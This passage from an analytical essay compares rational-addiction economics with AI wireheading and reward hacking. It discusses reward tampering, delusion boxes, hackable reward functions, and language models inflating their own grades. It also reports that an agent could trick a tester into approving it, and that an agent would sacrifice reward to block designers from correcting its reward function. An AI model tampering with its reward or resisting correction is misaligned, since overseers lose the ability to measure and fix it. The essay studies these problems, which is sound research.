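The same ambiguity affects recent work on soft drinks. In *Evaluating the Effect of Soda Taxes Using a Dynamic Model*, Kim and Ishihara (2026) report that American consumers look ahead and are rationally addicted to drinks containing caffeine, sugar or both. In their simulations, a tax of one cent per ounce on sugary soda cuts its consumption by 50.2 per cent, and the tax looks considerably less effective if the model ignores addiction. The simulations do not account for shopping across state borders or switching to other sugary products. The finding that consumers look ahead is evidence against simple habit, but it does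 not distinguish rational addiction from Gruber and Köszegi's model, in which consumers also look ahead.

### A direct test of consistency

Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, tried to separate the two models using Russian survey data from 2006 to 2018. Their main estimates cover 4,675 smokers. They used a fuller version of the standard equation, which includes both prices and consumption from last year and next year. In this version, present bias weakens the link to next year's consumption but not the link to last year's. The price effects give a separate estimate of g, and after adjusting for it, the two links should match if β is 1.

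The coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.407 for last year's consumption and 0.399 for next year's, and the estimate of g was 0.988. The test did not reject consistency (p = 0.991).

This is weaker support for Becker and Murphy than it looks. With the tastes used in the earlier worked example (α_cc = −1, α_cs = 0.3 and a decay rate of 0.2), lowering β from 1 to 0.7 would reduce the ratio between the two links only from 1 to 0.92. The test could easily miss a difference of that size, because the price effects it uses have standard errors about half as large as the effects themselves. Piccoli and Tiezzi can put an upper limit on β, also 0.991, but cannot estimate β itself.

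Plain persistence would also produce nearly equal coefficients, as in the drifting series above. Piccoli and Tiezzi used data on individuals and more careful statistical methods than the early studies, which makes persistence a less likely explanation, but they kept the form of equation that Dragone and Raggi criticise. Their test also compares consistent smokers only with naive ones, so it does not cover sophisticated smokers, who anticipate their own lapses.

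### One habit divided between causes

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an experiment to measure several of these forces separately. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded their Android phone use. The study ran from March to July 2020 and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

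A random quarter of the participants received a bonus of $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for each hour avoided. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, so the researchers could see whether they cut down in advance.

Independently, a random 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most of these participants could not immediately override a limit they had reached. They received no payment for using the limits. Participants also predicted their own future use, with a small reward for accuracy.

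| What Allcott and colleagues measured | Average result |
|---|---|
| Use while the bonus was in force | Down 56 minutes a day (39 per cent) |
| Use in the three weeks after it ended | Down 19 minutes a day |
| Use in the three weeks after that | Down 12 minutes a day |
| Use between the announcement and the start of the bonus | Down 5 minutes a day |
| Use with limits available, over 12 weeks | Down 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) |
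| Predictions by people with neither bonus nor limits | 6 minutes a day too low (4 per cent) |

The lasting effect of the bonus is evidence of habit formation, which is compatible with Becker and Murphy's model. The demand for limits is evidence that people have a self-control problem and know about it, and their low predictions suggest that they slightly underestimate it.

The small response before the bonus began does not fit the rational model. Most of the response came in the first half of the waiting period, when the announcement was fresh, but someone preparing for the bonus should have cut down more as it approached. In the second half, use fell by 2 minutes a day, 12 per cent of the 16 minutes that the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for habit formation. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would keep their use down after it ended, so they understood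 that the habit would persist, but they made little use of that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to choose as if one's present state will last.

Allcott and colleagues combined the effects of the limits and the bonus to estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and the researchers assumed that they removed all temptation. Using less now also weakens the habit, which reduces later use further. The researchers estimated the habit's strength and decay rate from how the bonus effect faded, from 56 to 19 to 12 minutes. Their model implies that the weaker habit eventually accounts for 0.49 minutes of every minute of the total reduction. The long-run effect of removing temptation is therefore 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent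 of the 153 minutes of daily use.

| Simulated long-run condition | Minutes of use a day |
|---|---|
| As observed | 153 |
| Without temptation | 105 |
| Without habit formation | 78 |
| Without either | 54 |

Habit formation doubles the effect of temptation, so the shares of the two causes are not additive. Removing temptation saves 48 minutes when habits are present but only 24 when they are not. Calling the whole behaviour either rational or mistaken would miss this interaction.

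The 31 per cent comes from a model that predicted the effect of the limits would grow as habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly over the 12 weeks. Participants were volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and they spent about half of the time saved by the limits on other apps. But if the limits removed only part of the temptation, the true share would be larger, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave higher figures. The estimate also does not mean that the other 69 per cent of use is good for people. The experiment could not measure the direct effect of accumulated use on well-being, so the researchers did not attempt a full welfare analysis.

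### Can the rational theory fit anything?

The philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Ole Røgeberg have objected that the theory of rational addiction can accommodate almost any behaviour. Becker and Murphy themselves use it to explain abrupt quitting, failed attempts to quit and binges. Under the theory, even ruining one's health for a brief pleasure is optimal for someone who is impatient enough.

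The statistical studies give the critics more evidence. Piccoli and Tiezzi calculate that one early study of smokers implied a yearly discount rate of 93 per cent, while the estimates by Becker and colleagues implied a rate of about −1 per cent, which would mean smokers care slightly more about next year than about this one. Economists have counted both studies as support for the theory, so it is hard to say what estimate would count against it.

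Becker's defenders can best reply that a theory can be flexible about individual life stories and still make predictions about prices that could prove false. The birth-certificate data could have contradicted the prediction that smoking falls once people know a price rise is coming, but did not. Eggs and oranges failed Dragone and Raggi's test, so the test does not pass every good. The rival models are also more flexible than Becker's. Gruber and Köszegi add β and a choice between naive and sophisticated smokers, while Bernheim and Rangel add a probability of losing control that can vary with a person's history and surroundings.

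This reply supports the claim that addicts respond to incentives and look ahead. It gives much less support to the claim that stopping addicts would make them worse off, which depends on their choices reflecting what they want. Consumption data cannot show whether they do, and there is a general proof that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's preferences. The critics' objection is strongest against this second claim, because Becker and Murphy's conclusions about welfare go well beyond the predictions that have survived testing.

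### Observations that separated the models

People's responses to announced taxes were evidence against simple habit models, but they could not distinguish Becker and Murphy's model from its other rivals. To do that, economists had to study what people do to influence their own future choices and what they expect those choices to be.

| Model | Cuts down before a known price rise | Pays to restrict own later choices | Underestimates own later use |
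|---|---|---|---|
| Simple habit | No | No | Not specified |
| Becker and Murphy | Yes | No | No |
| Gruber and Köszegi, sophisticated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gruber and Köszegi, naive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Yes, in the cold mode | Yes | No |

A consistent smoker might buy something that makes abstaining less painful, but has no reason to make smoking less pleasant, since they can choose not to smoke. Yet people regularly do this. Gruber and Köszegi describe smokers who bet with friends that they will quit, and a study whose participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. In the smartphone experiment, 78 per cent of those offered limits still had binding ones in the final weeks, and people gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. These self-imposed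 penalties and limits are the clearest evidence against the consistent addict, and they also count against a completely naive one.

People's predictions suggest that many are partly naive. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who had expected to continue. A consistent person with poor information could make such an error once. But in the smartphone experiment, people underestimated their use in survey after survey, even though the researchers always reminded them of their recent use.

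The evidence for the hot mode is less exact, as it comes mainly from clinical experience. Bernheim and Rangel note that addicts sometimes relapse years after withdrawal has ended, and that reminders of past use make relapse more likely. Treatments that teach people to avoid or manage these reminders can change their behaviour without giving them new information about the drug. Bernheim and Rangel also quote a description of a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that doing so was disastrous. If that description is accurate, beta-delta discounting cannot explain it, because Gruber and Köszegi's addict opposes the choice beforehand and regrets it afterwards, but prefers the drug while taking it.

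## What wireheading has been taken to mean

Researchers who write about wireheading disagree about which behaviour counts as wireheading, whereas economists seldom disagree about whether someone has taken a drug, even when they disagree about why. Most wireheading researchers trace the idea to an experiment on rats at McGill University, published in 1954.

### What the rats did

James Olds found the effect by chance. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Olds was using a hand-held button to send short bursts of current to an electrode in the brain of a free-roaming rat. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last burst.

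Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats switch on the current themselves. Each rat had three hours with a lever that sent current to its electrode and 30 minutes with a lever that did nothing (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). With the electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, the rats kept pressing as long as the current was on. At some other sites they avoided the current, and at others it made no difference. Olds and Milner called the stimulation "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself". This defines reward by what the animal does, without any claim about how it feels.

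Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the tests that followed. Rats pressed a pedal about 25 times in the first hour when it did nothing, at least 200 times when it delivered a rewarding current, and up to 7,000 times an hour with the electrode in the best place. To check whether the small box simply made them press compulsively, Olds tried a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet received any current that day, so they must have remembered where to find it. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated far more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food.

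The current clearly motivated the rats strongly, but they may not have enjoyed it. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, most psychologists and neuroscientists in the 1980s believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Experiments on food reward in rats then led some of them to separate "wanting" from "liking". *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* points out that an animal can keep approaching something without liking it. Some evidence that people enjoy such stimulation comes from one doctor's account of one man. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes a patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath who pressed a similar button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. Heath reported that the patient felt pleasure and warmth.

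The experiments also don't show whether pressing the lever was the rats' best option. The rats had little else to do in the box, and nobody knows what quantity, if any, a rat maximises. They would press the lever if the current is itself a reward, in which case constant pressing may be optimal. They would also press it if the current imitates a prediction error, as drugs do in Redish's model, but then they were overestimating the lever's value.

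Some later accounts go well beyond the 1954 results. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that pressing displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to an early death, which the three-hour sessions of 1954 could not have shown. In the longer tests that Olds reviewed, one rat pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Another, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day.

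A rat with an electrode at a different site pressed the lever about 5,000 times an hour in each of 15 daily sessions. In Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes the next dose more attractive, but this rat's pressing stayed steady, so its lever was more like the button in the button problem than like their addictive good.

### Direct stimulation and control of a measurement

Yampolskiy defines wireheading as triggering the reward system directly "instead of performing actions impacting the environment". One machine example is Eurisko, a 1970s program that changed its own rules as it looked for discoveries. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule got a high rating even though it did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the record of what had proposed them.

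Yampolskiy treats drug use as the classic human form of wireheading, and a chapter of his *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) is titled "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines". His 2014 article extends the term to people who counterfeit money or bribe teachers for grades. He objects that they collect a reward without doing anything useful for society, though the counterfeiters themselves may do very well.

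Yampolskiy's cases of wireheading include some that are mistakes and some that are not, so the comparison with addiction does not settle whether wireheading is a mistake. A machine that understands its own design might stop doing its work because it can produce its reward directly. Another might get stuck repeating a step that brings a partial reward and never reach its real goal. Yampolskiy writes that for people who have no real goal to pursue, wireheading is "as valid an activity as anything else".

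Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that whether a behaviour counts as wireheading depends on what the designers want. Suppose an AI is rewarded when a human tester presses a button to approve its behaviour, and it tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the designers want to send away satisfied, the AI has done what the designers wanted. The software and the behaviour are the same in both cases, so Armstrong concludes that "there is no natural category called 'wireheading'", only wireheading relative to a goal.

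On this view, an AI wireheads when it takes control of the system that measures a goal instead of achieving the goal. The measuring system must be much smaller than the thing it measures. An AI tasked with raising air pressure would be wireheading if it built a small pressurised dome around every barometer. If it pumped carbon dioxide into the whole atmosphere, it would be failing its designers in some other way. The boundary is vague, since the domes could grow until they merged into one that covered the planet.

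### Gaming and tampering

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the wireheading problem as agents being "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". Everitt's later work mostly uses other terms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

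In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) divide tampering further. An agent can influence the reward function, including the human feedback that trains it, or the information that the function receives. In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits the user's square, and the agent can change the function's settings itself by stepping on another square. The designer assumes that the agent will neither avoid the user nor touch the settings, and doing either counts as tampering.

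Walking around a square is therefore tampering only because of what the designer assumed about that square. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify tampering with the reward function from a standard Markov decision process alone. The same is true of the button problem as stated so far, because we cannot tell from its states, actions and rewards whether the button is part of the task or of the machinery that computes the reward.

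Under this definition, tampering need not increase the reward the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate question. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and would observe more reward as a result.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six things that an agent might corrupt: its reward signal, its reward function, its observations, the function that produces them, its beliefs, and the rule that updates its beliefs. The agent has a reason to corrupt only those that affect its reward. A cleaning robot that loses reward for seeing dirt could gain by closing its eyes. If it instead loses reward for believing there is dirt, and updates its beliefs sensibly, it could not gain this way.

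Majha and colleagues conjecture that every misaligned agent is either wireheading or gaming its specification, and they put the CoastRunners boat in the second group. The Next Web (2021) introduced readers to wireheading with the same boat and Olds and Milner's rats.

### Optimal or mistaken, and by whose standard

In a study of agents playing the video game Snake, Behzadan and colleagues define addictive behaviour only in terms of the agent's own short-term and long-term reward. The definition applies whether or not the agent interferes with anything.

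A third possible standard is the agent's own goal, which need not be reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers a device that feeds an agent false observations. A reinforcement learner would use the device if it raised the observed reward. An agent whose goals concern the outside world, as represented in an accurate model, need not be tempted. Hibbard compares this with deciding not to take methamphetamine because one knows that addiction would destroy one's present concern for health and family. Such an agent could still wirehead by accident. Yampolskiy notes that even if it judged changes to itself with 99 per cent accuracy, it would get one decision in a hundred wrong.

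The dispute between economists suggests two questions about each definition. Does it imply that the behaviour is optimal or a mistake? And by which standard is the behaviour bad: the given reward, the intended objective or the agent's own goal?

| Definition | Source | Optimal or a mistake? | Bad by the standard of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation | Yampolskiy | Neither | Intended objective |
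| Control of a measurement | Armstrong | Neither | Intended objective |
| Reward tampering | Everitt and colleagues | Neither | Intended objective |
| Incentivised shortcut | Everitt and Hutter | Optimal | Intended objective |
| Corruption of the agent's own parts | Majha and colleagues | Optimal in the cases they focus on | Intended objective |
| Addictive behaviour | Behzadan and colleagues | Mistake | Given reward |
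| Self-delusion by an agent with goals about the world | Hibbard | Mistake | Agent's own goal |

Most of these definitions refer to the designer's intended objective, which has no counterpart in the economics of addiction. Comparing wireheading to addiction can therefore confuse the complaint that wireheading is bad for the designer with the complaint that it is bad for the agent.

The comments on Armstrong's post contain a short version of the economists' argument. One reader suggested that heroin addicts rationally choose to feel good, and that only outsiders who reject their values see this as wireheading. Becker and Murphy would largely agree. Armstrong replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin, and that he himself did minor things, such as following the news, that he did not want before, during or after doing them. This behavior fits Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode better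 than present bias.

### One button, several verdicts

To apply the definitions to the button problem, we must specify what the button is. Suppose that in one version it is a target that the designers put in a game and mistakenly made worth a point. In the other, pressing it adds 1 to the value in memory that records the agent's reward. The designers assumed the agent would not change this value. The rewards are the same in both versions, and an agent with g = 0.9 always presses the button.

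| Definition | Target, R = 2 | Target, R = 3 | Memory, R = 2 | Memory, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation, control of a measurement or reward tampering | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incentivised shortcut | No | No | Yes | No |
| Addictive behaviour | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row depends only on what the button is connected to, and the last row depends only on whether pressing it gives up return. For an incentivised shortcut, the button must be connected to the reward machinery and pressing it must bring enough return to be worthwhile.

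If the designers were testing the button's durability, they would want the agent to press it. Pressing it would then no longer be wireheading in Armstrong's sense, even though it would still stimulate the reward directly and give the agent the same return.

Whether an agent counts as addicted also depends on how one adds up long-term reward. At R = 2.05 and g = 0.9, always pressing has the highest discounted return because R is below the threshold of 2.11. But over a long run, working yields an average of 1.025 per step, while pressing yields only 1. Behzadan and colleagues define the long-term total without discounting, then train their agents with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that always presses in this case is therefore addicted by their definition, even though its behavior is optimal under the discount factor they use in training.

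Their formal condition has a different problem, which is that it can class an optimal choice as addictive and so contradict the definition in words. The condition requires the drug to have the higher overall value but lead to a less valuable next state. At R = 2, pressing meets this condition even when every estimate is correct. The next state is worth 10 after pressing and 11 after working, yet pressing is worth 10 in total and working only 9.9.

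### Where the exploit happens and why

Most of these definitions specify where the agent interferes but not why. Where it interferes affects how the problem can be fixed. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, designers can in principle solve reward gaming by improving the reward, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and argues that preventing it requires systems in which agents cannot control their own reward signals.

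But we cannot tell from the place whether better learning would be enough. In the memory version, an agent that learned the true returns would go to work at R = 3, even with the memory unprotected, but would keep pressing at R = 2.

Some researchers do define wireheading partly by the agent's reason for doing it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to software for simulating idealised agents, describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do. This is true in the guide's own demonstration, where stepping on a blue tile sets the reward to the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. It would not be true of an exploit that gives a reward of 1 when doing the task as intended gives 3.

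Majha and colleagues, who extended that software, provide the best counterexample to the claim that definitions of wireheading leave out why the agent does it. They say they are mainly interested in cases where "exploiting the design is the rational choice for the agent". If that were part of their definition, an agent that pressed the memory button at R = 3 would not be wireheading.

Majha and colleagues' formal definition, however, does not mention reward or return. Under it, an agent that can affect its own parts is vulnerable to wireheading if its set of policies differs from that of an agent that can affect only the outside world. They add that an agent is wireheading whenever it acts on anything other than the state of the outside world. An agent that overwrote its reward memory by accident, or lowered the number stored there, would qualify. They admit that the definition might even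 include an agent that usefully improved the way it gathers observations. Rationality explains their choice of examples, but the definition depends only on what the agent acts on.

Behzadan and colleagues' verbal definition is a better exception because it implies a mistake. But it does not distinguish an agent that overestimates the button's value from one that has never properly tried working.

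Recent work has also applied the term "wireheading" to cases where giving up the task is not optimal. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a small grid puzzle in which they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also received reward for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs at once, the agents learned to solve the puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

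The reward did not favour this outcome. The total reward from relief could never exceed the needs' starting level, 0.75 in Metoyer's units, however often the agent reset them. In each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a solution to the puzzle worth at least 1.46 in total. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they can hardly have been following a plan to maximise reward.

Metoyer calls this wireheading in Everitt's sense of reward tampering, because the action changes information that the reward function uses. Abandoning the puzzle would not count as wireheading under the 2016 description, because the agents had no incentive to do it. The best solutions Metoyer found also use the reset action once or twice before reaching the goal. Reward tampering therefore covers agents that reset their needs, whether or not they finish the puzzle.

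## When exploiting a flawed reward is the optimal policy

Metoyer's agents abandoned a puzzle that would have earned them more reward. In the button problem with R = 2 and g = 0.9, however, an agent loses nothing under the given reward by abandoning its work, because always pressing is worth 10 and always working is worth only 9.47.

Errors in learning can help the designer here. From state A, pressing and then continuing optimally is worth 10, while working first is worth 9.9. Suppose that each time the agent chooses, its estimate of this difference is drawn from a normal distribution centered on the true value. This table shows the share of choices on which it would press, both in this case and when R = 3, where working is worth 0.42 more than pressing.

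| Standard deviation of the error | Presses at R = 2 | Presses at R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0% |

More data and computation usually shrink such errors. This eliminates the pressing at R = 3 but the work at R = 2.

### Impatience and foresight

At R = 3, pressing is optimal only if g is below 0.5. With g = 0.4, always pressing is worth 1.67 and always working is worth 1.43. Becker and Murphy would call this agent rational too. But a designer chooses an agent's discount factor, while nobody chose the addict's impatience, so a low g can be part of the designer's mistake. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.9 makes work optimal without any change to the rewards. At R = 2, raising g doesn't help, because pressing is optimal at every g below 1.

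Greater intelligence would not help either. Like Becker and Murphy's addict, an AI with far more foresight than any person could still follow an addictive plan if that plan were optimal under its reward and discount factor.

Such an AI might also have goals that economists rarely study. The Future of Life Institute's *Utility Functions* mentions extremely high or low discount rates and marginal utility that always increases. If each unit of a good is worth more than the last, the best plan tends to put everything into that good, much as in Becker and Murphy's strongest addictions.

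### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the "delusion box" that Hibbard discusses, which an agent can program to show it any false observations it likes. They asked which kinds of agent would use the box, assuming that the agents had unlimited computing power and had already explored enough to suspect that it existed. The agents differ in what gives them utility.

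A reinforcement learner gets utility from its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to report 1 at every step. It does not have to be certain that the box exists to try this. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Even if a world with no box would always give a reward of 1, the agent will try to use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is 67 per cent if r̄ is 0.5, and 91 per cent if r̄ is 0.9.

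A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If real success takes ten steps and the box can fake it in three, the agent uses the box once it thinks the chance that the box will work is above 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show something predictable.

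Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which gets utility from ruling out possible environments, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from a display it programmed itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard objects that this agent is too specialised to be a general solution, and notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. Their conclusion about the reinforcement learner is still hard to dispute, since no policy can earn more than the maximum reward at every step.

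Ring and Orseau also compare the box to drugs. The reinforcement learner needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still reason and see the world, unlike a human drug user. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

A wireheading agent that can still perceive its environment can also act to protect its source of reward. When the environment can alter the agent's code, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box gets full reward as long as its code stays intact. Under Ring and Orseau's simplifying assumptions, its best policy is then the same as that of an agent built only to survive. Designers therefore cannot assume that a wireheading agent would be harmless just because it had stopped doing its job.

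### Which pairs of rewards can conflict

A given reward can conflict with the intended objective even if the agent has no control over how anyone measures it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions, so switching from π to π′ raises one and lowers the other.

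In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot gets more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the person would prefer. If it covers the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank any two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

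That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy has a higher given return (1 versus 0.9) but a lower intended return (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite Markov decision process, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on return being linear in the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those counts raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies make all such changes available.

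The theorem rules out a reward that is simpler than the intended objective, still informative, and safe to optimise over all policies. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the given reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies can prevent reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every such list has an unhackable reward that ranks some policies differently from the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' action counts must not all lie on one line.

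The button problem breaks that condition. If y is the discounted number of times the agent chooses to work, its return at g = 0.9 is

10 + (0.9R − 1.9)y

The intended return rises with y, so the two rewards rank all policies identically at R = 3 and in opposite orders at R = 2.

Adding an option to idle, which gives no reward and leaves the agent in A, makes the pair hackable even at R = 3. An agent that works one time in ten and otherwise idles has a return of 2.48. Switching to constant pressing raises the return to 10, but no work gets done. The optimal policy is still to work every time, which has a return of 14.21.

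The optimal policy for a hackable reward therefore need not be an exploit. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that some known exploits are not optimal. They leave optimality out of their definition because training often stops short of the optimum and later improvements can change behaviour abruptly. In their example, a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah began to cartwheel under better optimisation and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

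### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose state A also contains a switch. Using it takes one step and gives no reward, but it rewrites the reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 10. An ordinary agent at R = 3 values the switch at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and working at 14.21, so it uses the switch.

Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove this incentive, which they call current-RF optimisation ("RF" stands for reward function). The agent still predicts what will happen after each action, but it scores those future states with its current reward function, so the 10s do not count. If it uses the switch, the best it can do is go to work one step late, which is worth 0.9 × 14.21 = 12.79. Going to work immediately is worth 14.21, so the agent does not use the switch.

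This also changes whether the agent presses the button, if pressing adds 1 to the memory that records its reward. The current reward function gives nothing for that, so the agent works even at R = 2. If the function itself awards a point for pressing the button, the agent still presses it. The method removes a reason to tamper with the reward function but does not correct a function that rewards the wrong thing.

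The agent can still gain by falsifying the information the reward function receives, as it would with a delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

An agent may even have a reason to stop designers from correcting its reward function. If designers notice it pressing the target at R = 2 and plan to stop rewarding this, the agent will work once the correction is made. Under its present reward function, that future is worth 9.47, compared with 10 without the correction. If the agent foresees this, it would sacrifice up to 0.53 units of reward to block the change. Gruber and Köszegi's sophisticated smoker will similarly pay to restrict a later self who wants something else. Everitt and Hutter also warn that an agent whose goal changes as it learns may try to avoid learning.

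Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that changing its goals might also help an agent cooperate or bargain. The calculation for the switch assumed that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. If others can inspect the function and respond to it, changing it might lead to better results even when judged by the original function.

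### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter proposed "value reinforcement learning" to stop an agent from falsifying its reward. Instead of maximizing reward, the agent tries to satisfy a utility function it does not know, and treats reward as evidence about that function.

This is not enough on its own. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at +1. Both functions value a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, it will become certain that the function favouring losing is the correct one. The agent therefore expects a value of 1 from cheating and 0 from the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further constraints, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

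They therefore allow the agent to take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards match those implied by its beliefs about utility. Setting the sensor to 1 breaks this rule, because the agent would be certain to see a reward of 1 although its beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Without the false evidence, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards, but it can no longer choose an action to push its beliefs in a convenient direction.

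In a small simulation, Everitt and Hutter's reward maximiser always chose a state with a false reward of 3, the highest available. Under most settings, the constrained agent's rule allowed it to choose only undistorted states.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's predictions of reward to match its beliefs about utility whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter only sketch how designers might arrange this. A one-step result is too narrow to overturn Yampolskiy's conclusion, two years earlier, that wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

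### Models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own answers has a simple way to control its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting prove that controlling the reward channel beats doing the task if three conditions hold:

- one action always produces the maximum observed reward, which they set at 1
- actions that do the task produce less than 1 on average, whatever the state
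- the reward-controlling action is available in every state.

Under these conditions, whenever the agent chooses a task action, it loses at least the difference between 1 and the task's highest average reward, and it can never make up the loss later. The result therefore holds for every discount factor.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. At R = 2, pressing the button is still optimal at every g below 1, even though it gives less reward than finished work and so does not produce the maximum reward.

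Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. They measured grade inflation, which is the model's average self-grade minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, they scored accuracy by similarity to a reference summary.

| Condition | What determines the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
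|---|---|---|
| Control | External score, with no self-grade | – |
| Honest | External score, ignoring the self-grade | About 0.55 |
| Self-grade | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

The models overrated their summaries even when this brought no reward, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. When Llama's own grades determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy on summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition.

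Inflation in the self-grade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. But because grades cannot exceed 1, a model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly can inflate its average grade by at most 0.2. Some of the difference between tasks may therefore reflect differences in accuracy rather than in how attractive the certain reward was.

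Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so awarding itself full marks was optimal for a model whether or not it did the sums. The experiment shows that training pushed grades towards that optimum, but whether a trained model wants reward is a separate question.

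### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

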